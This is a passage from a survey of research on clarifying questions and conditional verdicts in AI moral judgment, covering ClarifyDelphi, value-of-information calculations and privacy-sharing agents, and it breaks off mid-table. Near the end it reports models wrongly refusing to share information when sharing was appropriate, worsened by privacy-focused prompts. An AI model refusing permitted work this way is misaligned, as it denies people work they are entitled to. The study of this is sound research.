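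The system's weaker component is its judge, Delphi, which provides the default judgment that guides the answer generator and the probabilities that set the reward. The researchers also used Delphi to prepare some of the training data. They had GPT-3 write about 4,000 further "good" and "bad" answers, then used Delphi to decide which answer in each pair was the weakener. Mistakes in Delphi's verdicts can therefore enter at several points, and the reward contains no separate check on whether those verdicts are sensible.

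Delphi's high accuracy on held-out examples is limited evidence that ClarifyDelphi's reward is reliable. That accuracy was measured on a model built on the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, while the ClarifyDelphi paper reports using a much smaller one. It also measures how often Delphi matched people's labels overall, whereas the reward depends on how Delphi's verdict changes when a detail changes. Because the reward is based on divergence between verdicts, it is especially vulnerable to large shifts caused by details that should make no difference.

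Delphi makes mistakes of that kind. In examples that Jiang and colleagues published, it rates "mixing bleach with ammonia" as dangerous but "mixing bleach with ammonia for an experiment" as okay, although the fumes are just as toxic. The question "Why are you mixing them?" would therefore earn a high reward, because the answer "for an experiment" changes the verdict. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as conceding that Delphi struggles with potentially unlawful acts, and they give the example that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. A generator trained on the verdicts of a judge that accepts this excuse would learn to ask drivers whether they were in a hurry.

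These errors do less harm when they affect a question than when they affect a verdict. A user who gets a pointless question loses a few seconds, and a person reading the answers could still judge them sensibly. But in the interactive version, Delphi also gives the final verdict. If it gives too much weight to an excuse, the same error both prompts the question and determines the verdict.

### Whose missing facts

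All the workers who wrote and rated questions were in the United States and worked in English. The researchers collected no other information about them. Most of the people who produced Delphi's training data and the strengtheners and weakeners were also in the United States. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore describe the system's output as limited to Western and particularly American perspectives, and say later research should overcome this limitation.

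Delphi had already drawn criticism on this point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers research on machine moral judgment, describes Delphi's annotators as mostly educated crowdworkers based in the United States. The survey links the criticism to the fact that the developers presented Delphi as a possible future source of moral judgment rather than just a summary of what those workers thought.

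A narrow group of annotators also affects which facts seem to be missing. Workers wrote questions whose answers might change their own verdicts. If the relative ages of two people in an argument made no difference to them, they had no reason to ask about age, even though it could decide the verdict for someone raised to defer to elders. Delphi's probabilities would probably not shift much with age either, so reinforcement learning would not correct the omission. Location is another likely gap, because an American worker can take the country for granted and has little reason to ask where a kiss on the cheek took place.

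## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

ClarifyDelphi asks about every situation, even when no plausible answer would change much. A system that sometimes answers straight away has to weigh the likely benefit of a question against the trouble it causes the user. In the 1960s, decision theorists developed a way to measure that benefit, called the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to be after getting an answer than before asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that must either act on an incomplete request or ask for details. Its tests cover games, diagnoses, flights and shopping rather than moral verdicts, but the same calculation works for any decision with scores and probabilities.

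### Beliefs, scores and the cost of asking

The calculation starts from the possible values of the hidden fact, written θ, and a belief b(θ), the probability that the system gives to each value. It also needs a utility U(θ, a), which is the score for taking action a when θ is true. For a moral verdict, θ could be "the partner had agreed" or "the partner had not agreed", and the actions are the possible replies. The system then goes through these steps:

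1. It works out the expected utility of each action, which is the average score weighted by belief: EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).
2. It takes the best of these as the value of acting now: V(b) = max EU(a | b).
3. For a possible question q, it goes through each answer y the user might give, works out its new belief b′ after that answer, and finds the value of the best action under b′. Weighting these values by the probability of each answer gives the value of acting after asking: W(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b′).
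4. The value of information is the difference: VoI(q) = W(b, q) − V(b).
5. It subtracts the cost c of a question. If the best question still has a value above zero, the system asks it, updates its belief with the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

A question has value only if some answer would change what the system does, not just how confident it is in the same action. If the system's beliefs are accurate, the value of information is never negative before subtracting the penalty for asking, because the system can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives short proofs of both points.

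### The partner's messages

Someone asks, "I read my partner's messages. Was that wrong?" In this example, we assume the verdict depends only on whether the partner had agreed. A right verdict scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a hedge 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that the partner had agreed. Condemning the reader then has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Excusing the reader has an expected score of −0.4 and a hedge scores 0, so condemning is the best immediate reply. If the system asks about consent and gets a truthful answer, it will reach the right verdict either way and score 1. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than the penalty for asking, so the system should ask.

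If the chance of agreement is only 5%, condemning scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average. Asking would add only 0.1, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the system should give its verdict without asking. With these scores, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of agreement is between 10% and 90%.

"When did you read them?" is worth 0 at any probability, assuming that the time says nothing about whether the partner had agreed.

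Suppose a false condemnation instead scores −4, because telling innocent people that they wronged their partner does more harm than excusing guilty people. With a 30% chance of innocence, condemning scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and excusing still scores −0.4. A hedge scores 0, which beats both, so vagueness is a sensible policy here for a system that cannot ask questions. A system that can ask has an expected score of 1 minus the penalty for asking, so asking beats hedging if that penalty is less than 1. A conditional verdict could also avoid both errors.

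| Chance of agreement | Score for false condemnation | Condemn | Excuse | Hedge | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 5% | −1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | Condemn |
| 30% | −4 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | Ask |
| 5% | −4 | 0.75 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.25 | Ask |

*Expected scores for each reply, and the value of asking about consent before subtracting the cost of 0.2.*

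The last row shows why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor substitute for this calculation. The system is 95% sure in both the second and fourth rows, but it should commit in one and ask in the other.

These calculations assume honest answers. Suppose that everyone whose partner agreed says so, but one in five of the others falsely says the same. With a 30% chance of agreement and the original scores, the value of the question drops from 0.6 to 0.32, so asking is still worthwhile. If half of the others make the false claim, the value drops to zero, because a "yes" then raises the chance of agreement only to 46% and the system would condemn the reader whatever the answer.

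### How a language model supplies the numbers

Dong and colleagues get most of the quantities by prompting the model, with no extra training. In the guessing game and the diagnosis task, the model first writes five yes-or-no questions. It gives its belief as a probability for each candidate animal or disease. To predict the user's answer to a question, it generates the answer that would be correct for each candidate. It then adds the question and an imagined answer to the conversation and gives its updated probabilities. The experimenters set the value of a correct result and the penalty for asking a question.

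The method needs a short list of possible answers, so the researchers allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This allows "Did she agree?" but excludes "Why did you read them?", which is often the kind of question to ask under the path model of blame. To calculate the value of a why-question, a system would first have to sort the possible replies into a few groups, such as "she asked me to", "I was worried about her" and "I was jealous".

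### Results on the four tasks

In the guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the diagnosis task, which used real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In the flight task, it received five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from requests, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt", and scored the product the model bought.

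They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

| Task | Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (fixed number, up to 20) |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
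| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence) |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |

*Scores after subtracting the cost of questions, with GPT-4.1, from Dong and colleagues. The combined totals for animals and diagnosis match ten animal games plus one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.*

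The method does at least as well as the best alternative setting in four of the six rows and comes close in the other two. This is better than it looks, because the last column shows the setting that turned out best for each task and cost. Someone deploying such a system would have to find that setting by trial and error, and it changes from row to row.

In one pair of examples, the value-of-information method asked more questions when the stakes were higher. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it stopped after eight questions in an animal game and answered correctly at 55% confidence, while a system waiting for 90% confidence would have continued to the seventeenth. In a diagnosis, the threshold system would have stopped at the ninth question with the wrong disease. The value-of-information method continued to the thirteenth because an error was penalized ten times as heavily as in the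 game.

The researchers varied the penalty for asking a question more widely on the animal and diagnosis tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method led at penalties up to 0.05, by as much as 1.36 points, but fell behind at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. If the model's probability estimates were accurate, the method should do no worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

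### Divergence and information gain

Many systems use information gain, a simpler measure that ignores scores. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy once the answer arrives. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is 0 bits when the verdict is certain and 1 bit when two verdicts are equally likely. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces information gain to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956.

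Suppose a question has two possible answers. The first has probability p and leads to the distribution P over verdicts, and the second leads to Q. Before asking, the system's belief is the mixture pP + (1 − p)Q. With H for entropy, the information gain is:

IG = H(pP + (1 − p)Q) − p H(P) − (1 − p) H(Q)

ClarifyDelphi's reward, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a special case. In its formula, the terms containing log₂ P(x) and log₂ Q(x) add up to −½ H(P) − ½ H(Q), and the terms containing log₂ M(x) add up to H(M), where M is the average of P and Q. So:

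JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

This is the information gain when p is one half, so the divergence equals the true gain only if the two answers are equally likely.

For the partner's messages, the answer about consent determines the verdict, so H(P) and H(Q) are both zero and the divergence is 1 bit whatever the chance of agreement. The true gain is the entropy of the belief before asking, which is 0.88 bits at 30% and 0.29 bits at 5%. A system that used the divergence to decide whether to ask would treat these cases alike, although the question is worth 0.6 at 30% and 0.1 at 5%.

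Information gain does at least screen out idle questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent way to calculate it, as how much knowing the truth (here, the right verdict) would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. Nobody can guess when the person read the messages, but knowing the right verdict wouldn't make the time any easier to guess, so asking about it would provide no information about the verdict.

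Information gain doesn't account for the stakes. It stays at 0.88 bits when the score for a false condemnation changes from −1 to −4, while the value of information rises from 0.6 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two measures coincide under one scoring rule, in which a system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Choosing questions by information gain therefore means adopting utilities that treat a false condemnation and a false excuse as equally bad.

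### Systems that choose their own questions

Systems built in 2026 use both measures. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) train a system of the same name to clarify everyday requests. To measure disagreement, they have five different language models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is 0.45 or more, the request probably needs a question. To choose one, the researchers simulate a reply to each candidate question, have the five models answer again and keep the question that reduces the entropy most. They then train CLAIM, a single model, on the results.

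Choosing questions by information gain raised the share that asked about the right kind of missing detail from 43% to 55% on one of their tests. But in moral cases, disagreement among models is an unreliable sign that facts are missing. If all five models condemn the person who read the messages, the entropy is zero, even if 30% of such people had permission. A single dissent is enough to pass the threshold, even if it reflects a difference in values that no answer could settle. Yang and colleagues recognise that models can agree on an answer while essential information is missing, so they have another model judge whether the request is complete.

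Another approach rewards questions for leading to the right answer. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) rewarded a question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed model gave to the correct answer. They added a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, their model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. A similar model, given only a prompt to ask when necessary, asked more often in clear cases (41%) than in ambiguous ones (33%). Unlike ClarifyDelphi's reward, this one depends on the true reply, but it needs a known right answer for every training example. For moral verdicts, someone would have to supply the full story and judge it.

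Training may not carry over to moral questions either. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models learned from a program whose questions maximise information gain, but the skill did not transfer to a task left out of training. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, however, reports transfer to unseen domains.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand et al., 2026) uses both measures in a version of the game Battleship. The system uses information gain to choose the best question, and asks it only if the answer should raise its chance of a hit on the next turn enough to justify the delay. These methods raised the small model Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people from 8% to 82%.

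Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with information gain. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a few guesses about what the user wants and calculates the value of information for five candidate questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain instead gave answers of similar quality. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, that version and another that asked until its uncertainty was low needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. They kept asking after further certainty had stopped improving the answer. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The same study found that giving reasoning models more time to think generally led them to ask less.

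REVOIR also takes into account whether users can correct a mistake. When they could, it asked fewer questions and sometimes just answered and waited for an objection. Similarly, if a system wrongly condemns someone for reading messages, that person can reply that the partner had asked for help. But the users in these tests were simulated, and real people may be less forthcoming. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people answer a planning system's questions and respond to its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. In a moral case, users may also believe a wrong verdict and so not correct it.

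### When people ask instead of acting

People also weigh uncertainty against the effort of each reply, though less exactly than the formulas do. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 participants to choose replies in situations such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?". Participants could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks, they asked more often when they had no idea of the customer's taste than when they could guess it. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead.

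In a second experiment, 118 participants imagined a friend giving them an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" when there were one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated how likely they were to take each action on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points from one cabinet to two, but not at all from two to three, even though a random choice is wrong more often with three. Ratings for opening a cabinet without asking kept falling. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised ratings for asking by only 4.5 points. In these imagined scenes, people responded much more to whether they were unsure than to how serious a mistake would be.

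The researchers explain the first experiment with expected regret, the average amount someone loses by acting now instead of with full information. In the example of the partner's messages, condemning at 30% carries a 30% chance of scoring −1 instead of 1, so the expected regret is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, the same as the value of a question that settles the matter. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret instead of jumping at a fixed point. The model predicted how often people asked and outperformed versions without uncertainty or cost, but it missed some patterns in people's other replies, such as a preference for whichever type of drink the description mentioned last.

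Tsvilodub and colleagues did not fit the model to the second experiment because they saw no obvious common scale for its possible harms, such as the time wasted by a long answer and the damage to a broken door, which may be impossible to undo. Moral verdicts have the same problem, since someone has to decide how many unnecessary questions are as bad as one false condemnation.

### Who sets the scores

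The person asking for a verdict can reasonably judge how much of a burden a clarifying question is. REVOIR's users, for example, can set how many words they are willing to read and write per message. It is harder to let them set the penalty for a wrong verdict, because someone who read a partner's messages has an interest in setting a very high penalty for false condemnation. If there is a 5% chance that the partner had agreed to have the messages read, a penalty above 19 makes even a hedge better than condemning, so a system that couldn't ask questions would never condemn that person.

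The partner has the opposite interest, but raising the penalty for a false excuse from −1 to −4 leaves the value of the question at 30% unchanged at 0.6, because the system was going to condemn anyway and so could not have wrongly excused anyone. The penalty matters only when the default judgment is favourable. Developers could set both penalties themselves, but weighing harm to the asker against harm to the partner is itself a moral judgment.

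### Whether the probabilities are right

The method also depends on calibration, meaning that about 30% of the cases to which a system gives a probability of 30% should turn out to be true. Dong and colleagues found that the models' top guesses were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. Calibration was worse in a hidden-information game described in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), where only 1 of the 62 captures that one model made with high stated confidence was correct. Better calibration may also not be enough. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it improved the choice of experiments only when a program explicitly calculated the information gain.

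With these scores, an overconfident system loses four times as many points as an overcautious one. If the true chance of agreement is 30% but the system believes 5%, it condemns without asking and scores 0.4 on average, when asking would have scored 0.8. If the true chance is 5% but the system believes 30%, it asks needlessly and scores 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Even a well-calibrated model would need to base its estimate on the right population. When someone asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, the relevant figure is what proportion of the people who ask this had permission. That proportion is probably lower than among everyone who reads a partner's messages, because people with clear permission have little reason to ask. None of these studies estimates the proportion among those who ask.

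A system can avoid needing such probabilities by considering only the worst case. Tang and colleagues do this in a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. They value a hidden fact by its minimax regret, which is the most the planner could lose under the safest plan without knowing the fact. In the example of the partner's messages, the safest reply is a hedge, which always scores 1 less than the right verdict. The consent question is therefore worth 1 whether the chance of agreement is 30%, 5% or one in a million. A system that followed this rule would ask about any excuse it could imagine, however unlikely.

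Current models do poorly on the benchmark at picking out the facts that matter. Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a similar-sounding fact that doesn't change it, such as an early return time for a different vehicle. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the paired facts that didn't, and this difference disappeared on the largest tasks.

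Some facts matter only in combination, so a system that values each question only by the verdict it would give right after the answer may never ask about them. In one of the planning tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference on its own but changes the best plan once the other hidden facts are known. Likewise, learning that "partner" means a business partner may not change the verdict, since reading a colleague's private messages is also wrong. It still matters, because the next answer could reveal that the messages were in a shared mailbox.

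## Listing the circumstances that would change a verdict

A system can give a conditional verdict instead of asking about a missing fact. It then has to identify the facts that would change the verdict, which earlier models did poorly. Rao and colleagues trained a small model to do this. The model writes a context that makes a given action more or less acceptable and explains why. For example, setting a fire is less acceptable in a field of dry grass because the fire could easily get out of control.

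### Training a model on its own best examples

The researchers took their actions from Social Chemistry 101 and their first contexts from GPT-3. GPT-3 was expensive to run, and only about half of its contexts had the intended effect. They therefore used it only to get a smaller model started:

1. GPT-3 wrote up to two contexts in each direction for 60,000 actions, with a reason for each, which gave 212,000 contexts.
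2. Crowdworkers judged whether some 20,000 of GPT-3's contexts had the intended effect. The researchers trained a filter, called the critic, to predict these judgments, and it left 85,000 examples.
3. They trained Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on those examples.
4. The trained model wrote ten contexts in each direction for a new set of actions. The critic removed the weak ones, and a second filter removed repeats, meaning contexts that imply each other. The model then trained on the remaining 434,000 examples.
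5. The researchers repeated step 4 with the improved model, this time with 466,000 examples.
6. The resulting model wrote contexts for another 94,000 actions. The researchers pooled these with the earlier examples, applied a stricter version of the critic, and trained a final model on what was left.

A model that learns from its own output can end up repeating the same few contexts. When the researchers kept only the model's top context in each direction, the model from step 5 produced 2.2 valid and distinct contexts in ten attempts, compared with 5.2 in the full procedure.

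The contexts were scored on three qualities. Validity is the share of contexts that have the intended effect. Diversity is the number of contexts, out of ten, that are valid and different in meaning. Defeasibility is how strongly the contexts change the judgment. A significant change counts as 1, a slight change as 0.5 and no change as 0, and the score is the average.

| Model | Validity | Diversity | Defeasibility |
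|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.56 | – | 0.37 |
| Small model after step 3 | 0.54 | 4.78 | 0.42 |
| After step 4 | 0.60 | 5.05 | 0.48 |
| After step 5 | 0.62 | 5.21 | 0.50 |
| Final model | 0.71 | 5.69 | 0.56 |

*Human ratings, from Rao and colleagues. Software decided which contexts counted as repeats.*

Validity counts both slight and significant changes, so combining the two scores gives the share of contexts that changed the judgment significantly, which is about 18% for GPT-3 and 41% for the final model. This is the more useful improvement here, because a conditional verdict needs facts that can flip the judgment.

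Rao and colleagues also report that the final model beat GPT-4 on validity, by 0.86 to 0.77, but the critic assigned those scores. People gave the final model only 0.71. For GPT-3, the critic's score was slightly lower than people's (0.53 against 0.56). Several rounds of training on examples that passed the critic seem to have taught the model to write contexts that pass it, including some that people would reject. The lead over GPT-4 may therefore be an artefact, and language models have also improved a great deal since 2023.

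### What the dataset contains

The finished dataset has 578,000 contexts, or about five for each of its 115,000 actions. In a sample of 1,000, people judged 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the reasons to be valid. All three raters agreed on only 57% of contexts, and at least two agreed on 82%. The reasons are easier to get right because a rater only has to see that each one explains its context.

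Many contexts specify who the people are, how they are related, or when and where the action takes place. A questioner could therefore use a list like this to remember the relationships and settings that the path model of blame leaves out.

The final model makes three kinds of mistakes. Some contexts are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. Others have the opposite of the requested effect. For example, when prompted for a context that would make offering people money worse, the model generated one in which the recipient might be in financial difficulty. The model also has a Western bias. When the researchers prompted it for contexts that would make a lack of free speech worse, it produced "in a workplace setting" for the United States, Britain and Japan, but human rights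 abuses for Thailand, Korea and Russia. Rao and colleagues say nobody should use the dataset or the models for direct moral advice.

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's verdicts instead. In the study, 101 participants judged 300 scenarios built around six actions that involve killing, deceiving or breaking the law. For each action, the system groups the scenarios that drew similar judgments and treats each group as a moral context. The coverage is much smaller, but people have judged every scenario.

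### From a list to a conditional verdict

One action in Rao and colleagues' dataset is not wanting to be friends with an ex, which has the default judgment "It's ok". A bad breakup makes it more acceptable. Having children together makes it less acceptable, because parents who aren't friends will find it harder to raise them and the children may be confused. The breakup only supports the default judgment, so a conditional verdict can leave it out and use the fact about the children:

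"If you and your ex have no children together, it's fine not to want to be friends. If you do have children, it's wrong not to try, because raising them together will be harder and they may find it confusing."

The second sentence goes beyond the dataset, which records that children make the refusal less acceptable but not whether they make it wrong. Most of the added details that Sauter and Schirmer tested shifted models' choices without reversing them, so a list of contexts can't be treated as a list of reversals, and someone or something still has to judge each branch. Several listed contexts can also be true at once. Two people may have had a terrible breakup and have three children, and the dataset doesn't indicate which fact counts for more. Giving a verdict for both "yes" and "no" on a single fact avoids this problem, as long as no other missing fact matters.

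A hedge on the same question would be "That depends on your situation with your ex". The asker learns nothing from it, while anyone who reads the conditional verdict knows which half applies. The conditional verdict is also, unlike the hedge, specific enough to be wrong. Plenty of separated parents cooperate well without being friends, and a reader who thinks so can see which claim to reject.

Researchers often use "hedging" for both noncommittal replies and replies that give a separate answer for each possible case. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, classifies any reply containing "if you meant X" as a hedge. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, use "hedging with answers" for a reply that lists the possible meanings of a question and answers each one. A high rate of "hedging" in such work may therefore include definite replies.

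### How quickly the branches multiply

To weigh the length of a reply against the trouble of a question, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

In the example of the partner's messages, a right verdict scored 1 and asking a question subtracted 0.2. Suppose also that each branch takes 12 words and each extra word subtracts 0.005.

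| Missing yes-or-no facts | Branches | Cost of the extra branches | Cost of asking about every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

*Illustrative costs. Each added fact doubles the branches but adds only one question.*

With these prices, asking becomes cheaper at four facts, though readers' patience may run out sooner.

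One sentence can often cover every combination of facts. If any one of three facts would excuse reading someone's mail, for example, this sentence covers all eight combinations: "It was wrong unless she had agreed, the mailbox was shared or you had good reason to think she was in danger." Each combination needs its own verdict only when the effect of one fact depends on another. A "yes" to the question about consent may also make the remaining questions unnecessary.

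### Experiments with both formats

The studies from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare the two formats use factual questions, financial reports and database requests. None concerns moral verdicts, and the users are simulated.

Berant and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 9B ambiguous questions and had it guess one meaning, answer several meanings at once, or ask which was meant. On questions about financial reports, accuracy was 52.3 out of 100 when it always guessed, 54.6 when it always gave several answers and 62.7 when it always asked. On general knowledge the order was the same but the gaps were small (14.3, 15.7 and 16.3). A version trained to account for penalties on questions and on words did better than all three fixed strategies on both tests. It asked less often as the penalty on questions rose and gave multiple answers less often as the penalty on words rose. Stating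 the penalties in the prompt did not get Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask less. It asked in 24% of conversations when questions had no penalty and in 50% when the penalty was highest.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, got the opposite result. They trained a small model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its answer. Its lists contained every valid answer for 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a text and 74.1% of ambiguous database requests. The figures were 55.3% and 63.4% when the same model instead asked a clarifying question and then answered every reply a simulated user could come up with. Some of its questions were about the wrong ambiguity, and the simulated user sometimes missed a possible reply.

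The results probably conflict because each comparison favoured the format that its model already did well. Saparina and Lapata trained their model to write lists but not to ask questions. Berant and colleagues say that their untrained model was better at writing questions than at giving several answers. The comparisons therefore don't settle which format is better for a system that is competent at both.

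Asking can also take more than one turn. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. On factual questions, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the model asked 1.8 questions per conversation that it had already asked or the user had already answered.

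Asking questions first can also make users less likely to catch errors. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday choices, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions before replying. Those people felt better understood and spent less time checking the reply (55 seconds against 81). They also accepted 52% of the replies in which the researchers had planted an error, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted errors more often in the part of the reply that a question had covered than elsewhere (60% against 43%). If the same happens with moral verdicts, someone who has just answered a question about consent may be especially likely to miss that the verdict handles consent badly. A conditional verdict at least shows how consent affects the judgment, but the experiment didn't include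 one.

### When the asker picks the branch

Someone who asks whether they did wrong may prefer whichever listed circumstances excuse them, whereas someone who asks an ambiguous factual question has every reason to pick the meaning they intended. People can also answer a clarifying question falsely, but with a conditional verdict, they know in advance which answer will excuse them.

A conditional verdict also removes a safeguard, because it leaves the person to decide which branch applies. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that the partner had agreed, and condemning outright scored 0.4 on average. Suppose half of the people whose partner had not agreed take the excusing branch anyway. If the score depends on the verdict each person accepts, the conditional verdict averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = 0.3, before any penalty for the extra words. A system that asked could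 still condemn whatever the answer, and would score 0.4 minus the penalty for asking.

A conditional verdict stays true whichever circumstances the asker claims. Someone who lies in answer to a clarifying question gets a reply such as "You did nothing wrong", which they can show to their partner. If the reply is "Fine if she had agreed", the partner can point out that she hadn't. A conditional verdict also helps an honest asker who doesn't know whether their partner would have minded. They could only answer a clarifying question with "I'm not sure", but the conditional verdict tells them what to find out.

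### Mixing the formats

He et al. chose the format of the model replies in their training data by the number of options. They listed two or three options with an answer to each, listed four to eight without answers, and asked an open question if there were more. They didn't compare these cut-offs with others. For the partner's messages, a list without answers might be "Had she agreed, was it a shared mailbox, or were you worried about her safety?"

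Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the interpretations as multiple-choice options and letting the user type something else if none fits. That would suit moral cases well, because the fact that excuses someone may not be among the options the system generates. They acknowledge that nobody has established which format users prefer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) provides a little evidence on a related choice, from twelve people who tried a health assistant that gave an answer and clarifying questions together. They disagreed about whether the answer belonged above the questions or beside them, but all preferred it visible from the start rather than hidden behind a button.

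## Whether answers make verdicts more accurate

A truthful answer to a well-chosen question may not make a verdict more accurate, and ClarifyDelphi did not test whether it does. Two studies from neighbouring fields come closer to testing this, because they use verdicts that researchers can score. One concerns whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information, and the other how a court will rule on a civil claim.

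### Camber and the insurance agent

In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that handle a person's messages and must decide what information they may share. They built on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, rather than on secrecy as such. The theory describes each flow by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing.

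In one example from Yi and colleagues, an insurance agent wants to send a coworker her clients' insurance information in a direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it appropriate, assuming the company had standard security in place. Their slides for the paper list facts that would decide the verdict. Sharing is fine if the coworker is looking after the client while the agent is on leave, but wrong if the coworker is a friend who wants gossip.

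The examples came from two existing datasets, PrivacyLens and ConfAIde, which contained only cases where sharing is wrong, so a model that always refused would have scored perfectly. The researchers paired each case with one where sharing is fine, usually by changing what the agent shares (such as sales techniques instead of insurance details). This gave 986 examples based on PrivacyLens and 540 based on ConfAIde.

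Three models were scored on the precision and recall of their verdicts about sharing information. Precision is the percentage of "yes, share it" verdicts that are right, and recall is the percentage of appropriate cases that receive a "yes" verdict. With a neutral question, precision was 86–92% on the PrivacyLens examples and at least 99% on the ConfAIde ones, but recall was only 63–76% across both. Most errors were refusals to share information when sharing was appropriate.

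Small changes in wording greatly affected the verdicts. Adding a request to consider privacy norms lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall on ConfAIde from 75.2% to 33.0% and raised its precision by one point. Asking models to share as much as possible while respecting privacy raised recall in only two of six comparisons.

Yi and colleagues attribute much of this to missing context. They read the misclassified examples and found that many were open to either verdict. They also had Gemini judge each example 100 times with some randomness. Its verdicts varied more on the appropriate cases (an average entropy of 0.227 against 0.089 on PrivacyLens), where it also made more mistakes. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model's verdicts can also vary when it has every fact but the considerations are evenly balanced.

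### Finding the assumptions and filling them in

To find out which details were missing, the researchers had the model give a short reason with each verdict. Two of them read 61 of these reasons, without seeing the verdicts or the correct labels, and listed nine kinds of assumption. They then applied the list to 170 sampled examples. Assumptions about how private the information was appeared in 122, and assumptions about consent in 41.

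They next had a language model add a short detail to every example, in three ways. Neutral details, such as an award the person had won, favoured neither verdict. Field details extended one part of the description, such as the recipient, in a direction that supported the label. Assumption details did the same for one of the nine assumptions. The researchers call the whole procedure Camber.

| Dataset | Model | Nothing added | Neutral | Field | Assumption | Best assumption |
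|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
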